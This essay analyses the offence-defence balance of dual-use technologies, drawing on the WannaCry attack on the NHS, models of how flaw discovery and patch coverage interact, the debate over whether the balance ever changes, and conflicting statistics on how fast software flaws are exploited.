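# The offence-defence balance of dual-use technologies, and whether patching can keep pace with misuse

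## Dual-use technology and the time needed to repair a weakness

A dual-use technology is knowledge or a tool that can be used for both good and harm. Software that searches other software for flaws is dual-use, since a company can run it to repair its own products and a criminal can run it to break into them. Much of modern biology is also dual-use. The danger of such a technology depends partly on its offence-defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed relative to those a defender needs to prevent it. The danger also depends on time, because defenders can repair many weaknesses once they know of them, but the repair takes days, months or years, and an attacker may need less time to exploit the weakness.

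Proof-of-concept code is a short program that shows a flaw is real by exploiting it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency explains in its guide *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that researchers regularly give such code to software makers, who use it to understand the flaw and develop a repair. Publishing the same code can make an attack more likely. Whether the code helps defenders or attackers depends on who holds it and whether a repair already exists.

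The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that doctors and researchers already put the scientific abilities of general-purpose AI models to good use. Yet several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This concern came from the tests, not from an actual attack. The evidence of misuse is firmer for software, where security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

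### Exploits, patches and the catalogues of flaws

An exploit is a working method of attacking software through a flaw. Many flaws have no exploit. A patch is a repair for a specific known flaw, and software makers usually release it as an update that users or their IT departments install. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has issued a patch.

Defenders use the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme to give each flaw a common name. When someone discovers a flaw, an authorised body, such as a software company, an open-source project or a research group, assigns it a number and writes a record with a description and at least one public reference. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme with CISA's sponsorship, posts the record online. "A CVE" usually means one entry in this public catalogue. An entry shows that a flaw is publicly known,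 but not whether anyone has used it in an attack.

A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is a catalogued flaw with evidence of real attacks. CISA set up its KEV list in 2021 and, at the same time, ordered US federal agencies to patch the listed flaws within fixed periods, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and a clear action that owners can take, such as installing the maker's update. Failed attempts count as evidence, and so do attacks on honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up to attract intruders. Proof-of-concept code and scanning the internet for the flaw do not count. CISA's list therefore omits any flaw that attackers use without leaving reliable evidence. VulnCheck keeps a separate KEV list, so counts from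 the two lists are not interchangeable.

### The life of a weakness

A software weakness typically passes through six stages.

1. The weakness exists, usually without anyone's knowledge, from the day a programmer writes the faulty code.
2. Someone finds it. The finder may be the maker, an independent researcher, a criminal or an intelligence service.
3. An attack becomes possible, because someone has a working exploit.
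4. Defenders learn of the weakness, or of an attack that uses it.
5. The maker produces a fix.
6. The people who run the exposed systems install the fix.

Whether the patch or the exploit comes first can depend on who finds the flaw. If a friendly researcher finds it, the maker may finish the patch before any exploit exists, but a criminal who finds it may be able to attack for months while defenders are unaware of it.

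Response time is the time that defenders take to detect a threat, make a fix and deliver it to those exposed. For a single machine *i* it is a sum:

*R*ᵢ = *D* + *M* + *L*ᵢ

Here *D* is the time to detection, *M* the time to make the fix, and *L*ᵢ the time until someone installs the fix on machine *i*. The weakness is detected and the fix made once for everybody, but the fix has to be installed on each machine. Making it faster therefore doesn't help a computer whose owner never updates it.

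Coverage is the share of exposed systems that are fixed before the attack reaches them. If a thousand computers have a flaw and six hundred have been patched when the attack comes, coverage is 60%. Even if the typical machine is patched quickly, hundreds of others can remain unpatched. This matters a great deal with malicious software that spreads between machines without any user's help, because the attacker does not have to look for the unpatched ones.

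A disease outbreak follows much the same sequence. People are susceptible to a pathogen, and it starts to spread naturally, accidentally or deliberately. Doctors and laboratories detect the pathogen, developers make a test, drug or vaccine, and health services deliver it. Response time again covers detection, development and delivery, and coverage is the share of exposed people whom the remedy protects before the infection reaches them.

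### WannaCry, March to May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files within an organisation, which let it spread across networks automatically. On 12 May 2017 it struck organisations around the world, including FedEx, Renault, Russia's Interior Ministry and England's National Health Service (NHS), which was a prominent victim but not a specific target. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018), William Smart, then chief information officer for health and social care in England, cited a higher Europol figure of more than 230,000 computers in at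 least 150 countries.

Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. NHS Digital, the body responsible for national health IT systems, sent alerts asking hospitals to install it, first in mid-March and again in late April, though the two official accounts differ by a few days on the dates. The April alert followed a warning of a specific threat from BT, the telecoms company that ran the NHS's network. By the end of April, the only step left was for hospitals to install the patch.

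The WannaCry attack was first reported on the morning of Friday 12 May. The ransomware locked devices at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and community services. Another 46 trusts escaped infection but suffered disruption, in many cases because they shut down their own systems as a precaution. Smart found that none of these 80 trusts had applied the patch. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at more than 19,000, and five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

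Unsupported software explains only part of this. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing patches, but most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and for which the March patch was available. Hospitals had practical reasons for not installing it. Over half of local NHS organisations told Smart's review that they had put off patching when it was due because they feared the effect of downtime on clinical services. A badly applied patch could also make a clinical system unusable, and The Open University observes in its teaching material that many trusts would accept a security risk over a clinical one. For a single hospital, that choice is reasonable because the interruption is certain and immediate, while an attack may never come.

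Hospital trusts could not update some of the exposed equipment themselves, such as MRI scanners with Windows XP built in, which the vendors maintained. An engineer had to visit general practices that had no working arrangement for remote updates. NHS Digital had no power to compel a trust to act, and before 12 May the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the alerts. By then, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts at their own request, and none had passed.

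The closest available measure of patch coverage comes from general practices. According to the National Audit Office, 44% of them had applied the necessary patches by the evening of 14 May, two days after the attack began. Coverage was presumably lower on the morning of the attack, before the alarm was raised. Yet WannaCry infected only 8% of practices, which means that many unprotected ones escaped infection. Timing seems to account for much of the gap. Most practices close at the weekend, and on the Friday evening a security researcher activated a kill switch, a mechanism within the ransomware that stopped it from locking further devices. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believes that these regions fared worst because the attack reached them earlier in the day, before the researcher acted.

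WannaCry was an easy test of defence. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called it "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security practice could have prevented (quoted in *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator). Scientific American's *WannaCry Report Shows NHS Chiefs Knew of Security Danger* contrasts it with a true zero-day, for which no patch would have existed and which could have hit the NHS much harder. Defenders had found the weakness and made a patch weeks before the attack, but the patch had not reached the machines that were hit.

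Some trusts also had warning from earlier infections of their own systems. Northern Lincolnshire and Goole NHS Foundation Trust cancelled 2,800 appointments after a ransomware attack in October 2016, and WannaCry infected it seven months later. Barts Health in London, one of the country's largest trusts, had also been infected before WannaCry.

Fifty-nine days is a long time by current official standards. In June 2026, CISA issued a new directive on patching for US federal agencies and warned that artificial intelligence may further narrow the time between a patch's release and possible exploitation (CISA, 2026). CyberScoop reports that agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and then check whether an intruder got in first. Such a deadline governs only how quickly agencies install a fix that already exists.

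### Patches and other kinds of protection

Patching is one of several forms of protection, and WannaCry illustrates nearly all of them. Prevention stops a weakness from arising or keeps the means of attack from attackers. The government had told NHS trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP, and a trust that completed the move had no XP machines left to attack. Hardening protects against whole classes of attack, known or not. A standard example is a firewall, which filters the traffic entering a network. The National Audit Office found that proper management of internet-facing firewalls would have guarded trusts against infection whether or not they had patched. In public health, ventilation that clears the air of any airborne germ is a form of hardening, whereas a vaccine against one virus is closer to a patch.

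Deterrence may stop people from attacking if they expect to be arrested or to gain nothing. The NHS paid no ransom and the National Crime Agency opened an investigation, which may discourage future attackers but could not help on the day of the attack. Recovery limits the loss after an attack. Engineers had rebuilt and patched systems at 95% of the infected general practices by 17 May and at the rest by 19 May, neighbouring hospitals took in diverted patients, and staff typed up the records they had kept on paper.

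Only a patch requires defenders to identify the particular weakness first. Response time therefore matters a great deal to any strategy that relies on patches, and much less to a firewall that an engineer configured correctly the year before. The distinction is not absolute, because owners waiting for a patch can often protect the system with a workaround, which is a temporary manual change. CISA recommends doing this rather than leaving the flaw open.

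### The question and two rival answers

Governments have to judge, before the evidence is complete, whether finding weaknesses, repairing them and then changing the rules can keep up with people who misuse dual-use technologies, above all through software exploits and engineered pathogens. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" in the case of AI, because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

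According to the feedback argument, small incidents reveal weaknesses early enough for people to correct them before a catastrophe. The first attackers are clumsy and do limited damage, and engineers, doctors and legislators learn from each incident where the defences are weak. By the time a more capable attacker comes along, they have fixed the obvious weaknesses.

The time objection to fixing weaknesses after incidents is that advanced tools can make the first serious misuse too fast or too large for this to work. Learning from incidents requires time between the warning and the disaster. If a new tool lets an attacker go from discovering a weakness to causing widespread harm before defenders can detect the attack and make and deliver a fix, the first incident may be catastrophic.

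## What the offence-defence balance measures

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war between states. The political scientist Robert Jervis set it out in a 1978 article, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) calls foundational. Jervis wanted to explain why states with no wish to conquer anyone still arm against each other and sometimes go to war. Part of his answer was the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe. The dilemma is severe when attack is easier than defence, because a state that waits for its enemy to move may lose everything. When defence is easier, states can fortify their borders without threatening each other.

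Jervis separated two questions about the balance. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on attack. The second is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has. European governments misjudged both before 1914, even though they could already see the weapons. They remembered Bismarck's short, easy victories and expected the attacker to win the next war quickly, but trenches and machine guns stopped their armies.

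### A ratio of costs

In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, also scholars of international security, narrowed the concept. They treated the advantage of striking first as a separate matter and defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A high ratio favours the defender. If a country has spent $1 million on its defences and an invader needs $3 million to overcome them, the ratio is 3 to 1.

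The same ratio can describe a cyberattack if control of a network takes the place of territory. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that such definitions contain hidden assumptions. In an earlier version by Sean Lynn-Jones, a single ratio describes the whole contest, so if $3 million beats $1 million, then $6 million must beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this by measuring the attacker's cost against what the defender has deployed, so the ratio can change as the defender spends more. Both versions assume that success is certain and all-or-nothing, but an attack on a country's power grid might black out one region, several, or none.

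The measured balance also depends on whether analysts count what each side gives up in money, in capabilities such as tanks, or in the harm it accepts to take part in the contest. Harm is often the most relevant of these and the hardest to measure. For the hospitals that put off patching before WannaCry, much of the burden of defence was lost clinical time, which a comparison of security budgets would miss.

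### Slayton's objection

Many analysts and policymakers who applied the idea to computer networks concluded that attackers have the advantage. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, disputes both the conclusion and the method. Because a ratio of costs leaves out why anyone would attack or defend, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) compares the benefit of the attack minus its cost with the benefit of the defence minus its cost.

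Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, uses Stuxnet as her test case. The United States and Israel designed this malicious program, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. She estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. The attack set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. Judged by cost, the defender had the advantage. But both sides appear to have valued the programme at about $10 billion a year, so the expense probably deterred neither.

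The attackers spent most of their money on intelligence. Breaking into a computer is relatively cheap, but damaging the machinery it controls without anyone noticing requires knowledge of that machinery. Engineers often share such knowledge without writing it down, so spies had to collect it in person. Slayton concludes in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that attackers lose much of their advantage when they turn from information networks to physical infrastructure.

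Slayton concludes from this that the balance is, more generally, "a dyadic, not systemic, variable". It belongs to a particular pair of opponents and depends on how well each manages complex technology and how complex its goal is. Complexity helps attackers in one respect, because a large system contains so many flaws that its defenders are unlikely to find them all before somebody else finds one. But a software maker can test for common errors before release, a defender has full access to its own system while an attacker has only a few ways in, and a well-run organisation routinely scans and updates its machines. She attributes most failures of cyber defence so far to bad management.

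WannaCry is consistent with this. NHS trusts faced the same ransomware and had received the same advice to patch, yet most escaped infection. Timing explains part of the difference, but their preparation also differed, and no single figure for the balance between ransomware and hospitals would describe them all.

Stuxnet is weaker support for a general claim. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected in a review that it is probably an outlier. Slayton answered that scholars study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they were important, not typical. Stuxnet's importance justifies studying it, and one case is enough to refute the claim that attack is always cheaper, but not to show that attack is usually expensive. A ransomware gang that will accept payment from anyone has a far simpler goal than a government trying to sabotage one underground plant.

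Slayton also doubts that anyone can measure the balance precisely. Many victims keep breaches secret, and intruders rarely disclose the failed attempts that preceded a success, which are part of the cost of an intrusion. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's annual cyber defence exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took. He replied that the organisers did not record this because logging each attempt would distract the participants, and that the exercise was in any case too artificial to be a good source of data.

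A new tool can still shift the balance. If software that finds flaws becomes cheap, it changes the skills of many attackers and defenders at once, and so changes the balance between many pairs of opponents. Researchers can study the direction of that change even while the starting point is in dispute. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes this approach. It reports that scholars lean towards the view that cyberspace favours offence but have reached no consensus, and it examines which way AI may push the balance from its current position.

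### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any combination of spending by the two sides:

*E*[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's, and *E*[*S*] the success the attacker can expect on average. Success can mean square kilometres captured, the number of flaws acquired, or whether the attack worked.

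Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate the balance from this function in two ways. They can fix a level of success and calculate how far the defender's spending exceeds the minimum the attacker must spend to reach that level. Or they can fix the ratio between the two sides' spending, for instance at one to one, and calculate how well the attacker does. In both cases a higher number means an easier attack, the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. Both numbers can change when the two sides raise their spending in step.

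A wall along half of a border is nearly useless because an invader can walk round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of the expense, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have gained more from them than Germany.

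In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, the defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. In one case they plot, the front has ten points, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any of them. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at a single point. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units of the attacker's force get through. This rises to 1.2 with two units each, then falls to 0.8 with four and to zero with five. As both forces grow, the attacker at first has more troops to send through thinly held points, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

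Their model of software flaws behaves in much the same way. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker acquires a zero-day when it finds a flaw that the defender has not found. The expected number is

*E*[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and neither side can find more flaws than exist. The fraction is the share of flaws still unknown to the defender. Giving both sides a better search tool has the same effect as increasing both sides' effort, so the model is relevant to automated flaw-finding.

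### An illustration with 100 flaws

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not estimates for any real system. A program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The attacker can use a flaw if it has found it, which has probability *p*, and the defender has not, which has probability 1 − *p*. On average the attacker therefore has

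100*p*(1 − *p*)

usable flaws. If each side finds a fifth of the flaws, the attacker has 16. The number peaks at 25, when each side finds half, and then declines. Once both sides find everything, the attacker has none that the defender doesn't know about.

This calculation assumes that finding a flaw is the same as fixing it on every machine. WannaCry showed that it is not, so the illustration needs a term, *c*, for coverage. A flaw is now closed on a given machine only if the defender has found it and the patch has arrived, which has probability *cp*. The average number of flaws that the attacker can use against a machine becomes

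100*p*(1 − *cp*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, 100% coverage | Usable flaws, 80% coverage | Usable flaws, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 27 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 31 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 29 | 48 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

With 80% coverage, the peak is higher, at about 31 flaws, and comes later, when each side finds about 63% of all flaws. The number then falls, but only to 20 when both sides find every flaw, because a fifth of the machines remain open to whatever the attacker finds. The attacker also had 20 when each side found only a quarter of the flaws, so the large improvement in search by both sides leaves the defender no better off.

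The number of usable flaws peaks at *p* = 1/(2*c*). When coverage is 50% or less, the peak is at or beyond *p* = 1, so the number keeps rising as *p* rises, and more search by both sides always helps the attacker. The 44% coverage measured at England's general practices just after WannaCry struck is below this threshold, though one flaw in one health service is weak evidence about software as a whole.

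An average of 25 usable flaws may also understate the danger, because an attacker needs only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's other measure accounts for this. With complete coverage, if a defender finds 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one that works, so the defender's effort is 25 times the attacker's. If the defender finds 90, the attacker needs to find ten, and if the defender finds 99, the attacker needs to find all 100, so most of the benefit of defensive search comes from finding the last few flaws.

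### What the result depends on

The decline to zero requires a fixed stock of flaws. Programmers add new code all the time, and if they introduce flaws as fast as defenders remove them, the defender never reaches the right-hand side of the curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this, and think the long run would decisively favour defence if tools let defenders find large majorities of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. The evidence on whether flaws run out in practice is mixed.

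When both sides search only a little, the defender's work hardly matters. If each side finds 5% of 100 flaws, the attacker has 4.75 usable ones on average, compared with 5 if the defender had done nothing. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that this is the situation in practice, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so repairing it achieves little. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this is true at low levels of search, but repairs make more difference as both sides find more of the flaws, provided that the search can go far enough.

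The two searches also have to be independent. People look for flaws in their own ways, whereas two automated tools may well find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. If both sides find the same flaws, the attacker has no zero-days. Incomplete coverage limits this benefit too, because the attacker can still use 100*p*(1 − *c*) flaws against the average machine. At 80% coverage, that number rises steadily to 20 as the shared tool improves.

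Equal effort may be the least realistic assumption. If coverage stays at 80% but defenders find 80% of the flaws and attackers find 20%, the attackers have about 7 usable flaws. If the two sides swap tools, the attackers have about 67. In this example, which side has the better tool matters much more than how good the tools are on average.

The model also leaves out response time, which is a serious gap for a strategy that relies on patches. Each side invests once, and a flaw that the defender finds a day too late still counts as closed. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general model has a single round. They expect that extra rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, though they have not explored the question in depth. In the illustration, delay is reflected only in *c*. A faster attacker lowers *c* even if administrators patch as quickly as before, because fewer patches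 arrive before the attack.

For other kinds of conflict, Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- Wherever the defender commits as much as it usefully can, the attack at that point almost always fails.
- With enough investment, the defender can do this at every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one poorly defended point.
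- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, 2.5 out of 10 missiles get through, or 25 out of 100. As both sides add weapons, the number getting through rises without limit unless the ship can fill the sky with interceptors, which would start to interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of drones, which can hover and coordinate, might do better.

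Software with incomplete patching fails the first condition. Even when the defender has found a flaw and done all it can to repair it, the attack still works against machines that the patch has not reached, so the curve for 80% coverage ends at 20 rather than zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and their second condition may not hold there either, because a defender would need protection against every pathogen that an attacker might choose.

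### Whether the balance ever changes

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the balance has rarely shifted in the past. These accounts would lead one to expect frequent shifts, because they hold that the balance depends on spending, skill, goals and coverage. Tabarrok offers three kinds of evidence for his claim.

Since the 1970s, the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude, and encryption, the internet and smartphones have appeared. Yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with the growth of the online part of the economy. In biology, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without any noticeable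 effect on the number of biological attacks or the damage they do. The share of the world's population dying in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker has to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore gives nobody a lasting advantage. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance carries the burden of proof.

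Tabarrok's evidence on war deaths has drawn the most detailed criticism. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a published reply, objects that deaths do not measure the balance. The balance concerns a pair of opponents and usually a piece of territory, while the death rate also depends on how many wars there are and how long they last. When defence has the advantage, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. The death rate can therefore stay steady even if the balance swings widely. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, lists some well-known candidates for such swings: castles favoured the defender until cannon could break them, and barbed wire and machine guns did so until tanks arrived.

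The reply proposes territory as a better measure, since some theorists expect states to become fewer and larger when attack is easy. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four political units could have controlled 100,000 years ago. Territory is only slightly closer to what Jervis had in mind, because states have also grown by purchase and by settling thinly populated land, and because a trend over 100,000 years can't be used to isolate the effect of a particular invention.

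Two further points in the reply do not depend on finding a better measure. The first is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Stronger societies have often conquered or destroyed weaker ones, and the winners' later need to defend themselves did not help the losers. The second is that the most destructive wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population were unknown before 1600 and have occurred several times a century since. One reader of the reply suggested that this rise may reflect the size of the alliances as much as the power of the weapons. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of Britain's population but only a tiny share of the world's, while the two world wars involved much of the world at once.

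The cyber evidence suits Tabarrok's argument better because it concerns harm relative to what is at stake, but it is limited. Governments keep most of their offensive operations secret, as another commenter noted, so outsiders see only part of what happens. Spending also grew 4% a year over four decades, which is nearly a fivefold increase. If damage stayed in proportion to the online economy over that period, defenders may have held their position by spending more. That is good news for defence in general, but it isn't evidence that new technology left attackers' costs unchanged.

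The biological evidence is the weakest. Very few people have tried to carry out a biological attack, and cheap sequencing removes only one of the obstacles. Attacks may be rare because they are still difficult, or because hardly anyone wants to carry them out. The pseudonymous writer Gwern compares them to nuclear weapons far larger or dirtier than any state has built. Physicists believe such weapons are feasible, but the few governments able to make them had no use for them. Tabarrok's explanation for stability also fits biological attacks badly because, as the commenters Wei Dai and David Manheim point out, someone who wants to kill as many people as possible with a pathogen has nothing to defend afterwards.

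### Tabarrok's later argument from equilibrium

In a later essay, Tabarrok made a stronger argument, which does not depend on the balance staying constant. He compares fears about new weapons to predictions in the 2000s that dwindling oil would bring down the economy. The forecasters assumed that prices would keep rising, but forgot that high prices would lead people to find new oil and use other materials. He thinks people who warn about new weapons similarly assume that attackers will keep improving while defenders will not.

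The value of what is at risk sets an upper limit on the harm, and the more valuable it is, the more ways of protecting it are worth the money. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to kill an American president, but assassinations did not rise steadily, because the Secret Service put presidents behind bulletproof glass and in armoured cars. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies will buy any defence that works and costs less than the ships they would otherwise lose.

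This corrects forecasts that count only what a new tool does for attackers. It also explains how the balance can shift while the damage does not, which would reconcile Tabarrok's flat trends with Stewart's examples of cannon and machine guns. But the argument works only if an affordable defence exists and the people who must pay for it are the ones who would suffer from the attack. The Secret Service will spend almost any amount to protect one person. An NHS trust avoided some disruption by leaving its computers unpatched, but part of the risk fell on the neighbouring hospitals that had to take in its patients.

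Restoring the balance can also take much more effort than upsetting it. In the illustration with 100 flaws, suppose each side at first finds 20% of them and coverage is 80%, which gives the attackers about 17 usable flaws. If a new tool then lets the attackers find 80%, the defenders would have to find about 99% to get back to 17, or 79% if they could raise coverage to 100%.

Adjustment also takes time, and an argument about equilibrium does not show how much. Another commenter on Tabarrok's first essay accepted that the two sides return to equilibrium in the long run, but asked how long that takes and "what mischief is caused in the meantime". One of his examples was the Mongols, who he estimated stayed ahead of their enemies for 60 years because of their advances in logistics.

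## How fast software flaws are exploited and patched

In software, analysts can at least try to measure how much time defenders have. They usually call this the time to exploit, which is the time between a flaw or its patch becoming public and the first known attack. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, put it at minus seven days, while VulnCheck put it at 80 days. Both figures can be right, because the two companies measure from different events, count different flaws and use different averages.

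### Why the published figures conflict

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's estimated mean for 2025, which is negative because on average the attack came before the patch. *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, gives a median of five days for the same year. VulnCheck's median in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) is 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The steepest fall is in *The Collapse*, from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig set up. It gives a median of 771 days for 2018, six days for 2023, four hours for 2024 and zero for 2025.

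| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant: mean of −7 days | Release of the patch | First known attack | Exploited flaws whose first attack Mandiant can date or estimate | Long-running zero-days pull the mean down |
| Rapid7: median of 5 days | Publication of the CVE entry | CISA adds the flaw to its list | Serious flaws on CISA's list | The listing comes later than the attack |
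| Garrity, for VulnCheck: median of 80 days | Publication of the CVE entry | Earliest evidence of an attack | All flaws new to VulnCheck's list, whatever their age | Old flaws push the median up |
| Zero Day Clock: median of zero | Publication of the CVE entry | First confirmed attack | Exploited flaws, grouped by the year in their CVE number | Slow attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet |

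Mandiant's mean time to exploitation depends heavily on zero-days. Of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 that Mandiant analysed, 97 were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The mean that year was five days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024. These figures are less precise than they look because victims often withhold the date of the first attack or give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Mandiant's business is also responding to serious intrusions, so the attackers it encounters are probably more likely than most to have a zero-day.

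Rapid7 measures the time until CISA adds a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, not the time until the first attack. It counts only flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, which are presumably the ones attackers want most. Nucleus Security's *Exploited Before CISA KEV* reports that attackers have often been using a flaw for days or weeks before CISA lists it, and runZero's *KEVology* found that exploit tools often appear days, weeks or years before then. Rapid7's median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to five, which could mean that attackers became faster, that CISA did, or both.

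VulnCheck measures the time to the earliest evidence of an attack, but it includes every flaw it added to its list during the period, even some that had been public for years. These older flaws probably explain much of the difference between Rapid7's figure of five days and VulnCheck's figure of 80.

The Zero Day Clock groups flaws by year, which makes exploitation in recent years look faster than it is. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018 and only months to exploit one from 2026, so a two-year delay cannot yet appear in the 2026 figure. Delays for the early years may also be overstated. CISA started its list in 2021, so if the Clock has no better date for an attack on a 2018 flaw than CISA's listing, it records a delay of more than two years. Attackers may well have sped up since 2018, but the Clock can't be used to measure by how much.

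The Zero Day Clock has also changed its method. In February 2026 it measured the time to the first working exploit, whether or not it had been used in an attack, but by June it counted only confirmed exploitation. The security blogger Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the site's 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits are a tiny fraction of all known vulnerabilities. When Tom's Hardware (2026) covered the site, the site's mean time to exploit for 2026 was just over a day. In a similar chart in Gerlach (2026), *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, from August, the average is minus 23 hours.

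### Mean and median in an invented example

Suppose that attackers exploit ten flaws, with these delays in days between the patch and the first attack:

−150, −30, −5, 1, 3, 5, 8, 14, 30, 54

The delays add up to −70 days, so the mean is −7 days, or a week before the patch. The median is 4 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 3 and 5. The patch came first in seven of the ten cases, and the mean is negative only because of a single zero-day that attackers had used for five months. The mean of the other nine flaws is about plus 9 days.

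A long delay has the opposite effect. If the last flaw is first attacked 754 days after its patch instead of 54, the mean rises from −7 to 63, while the median stays at 4. But an analyst who counts one year after the patches came out will miss that flaw, because nobody has attacked it yet. The other nine have a mean of −14 and a median of 3, so the results differ only because of when the analyst counted.

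The mean and median are just as far apart in real data. Rapid7's median is five days and its mean is 28.5 days. The security company Tenable measured the time between the publication of a CVE entry and of a working exploit, and found a mean of about 21 days and a median of three. A hospital cannot work out from either average how long it has to patch. It needs to know what share of flaws attackers exploit before its usual patching date, which requires the full distribution of delays.

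### VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026

Garrity counted 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.4% of them on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, compared with 28.9% in 2025. VulnCheck's review of 2025 (2026) counted 884 flaws for that year. The longer edition of Garrity's report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), breaks the flaws down by delay.

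| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days, largely because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026. The lower median is therefore weak evidence that attackers now move faster after a flaw becomes public.

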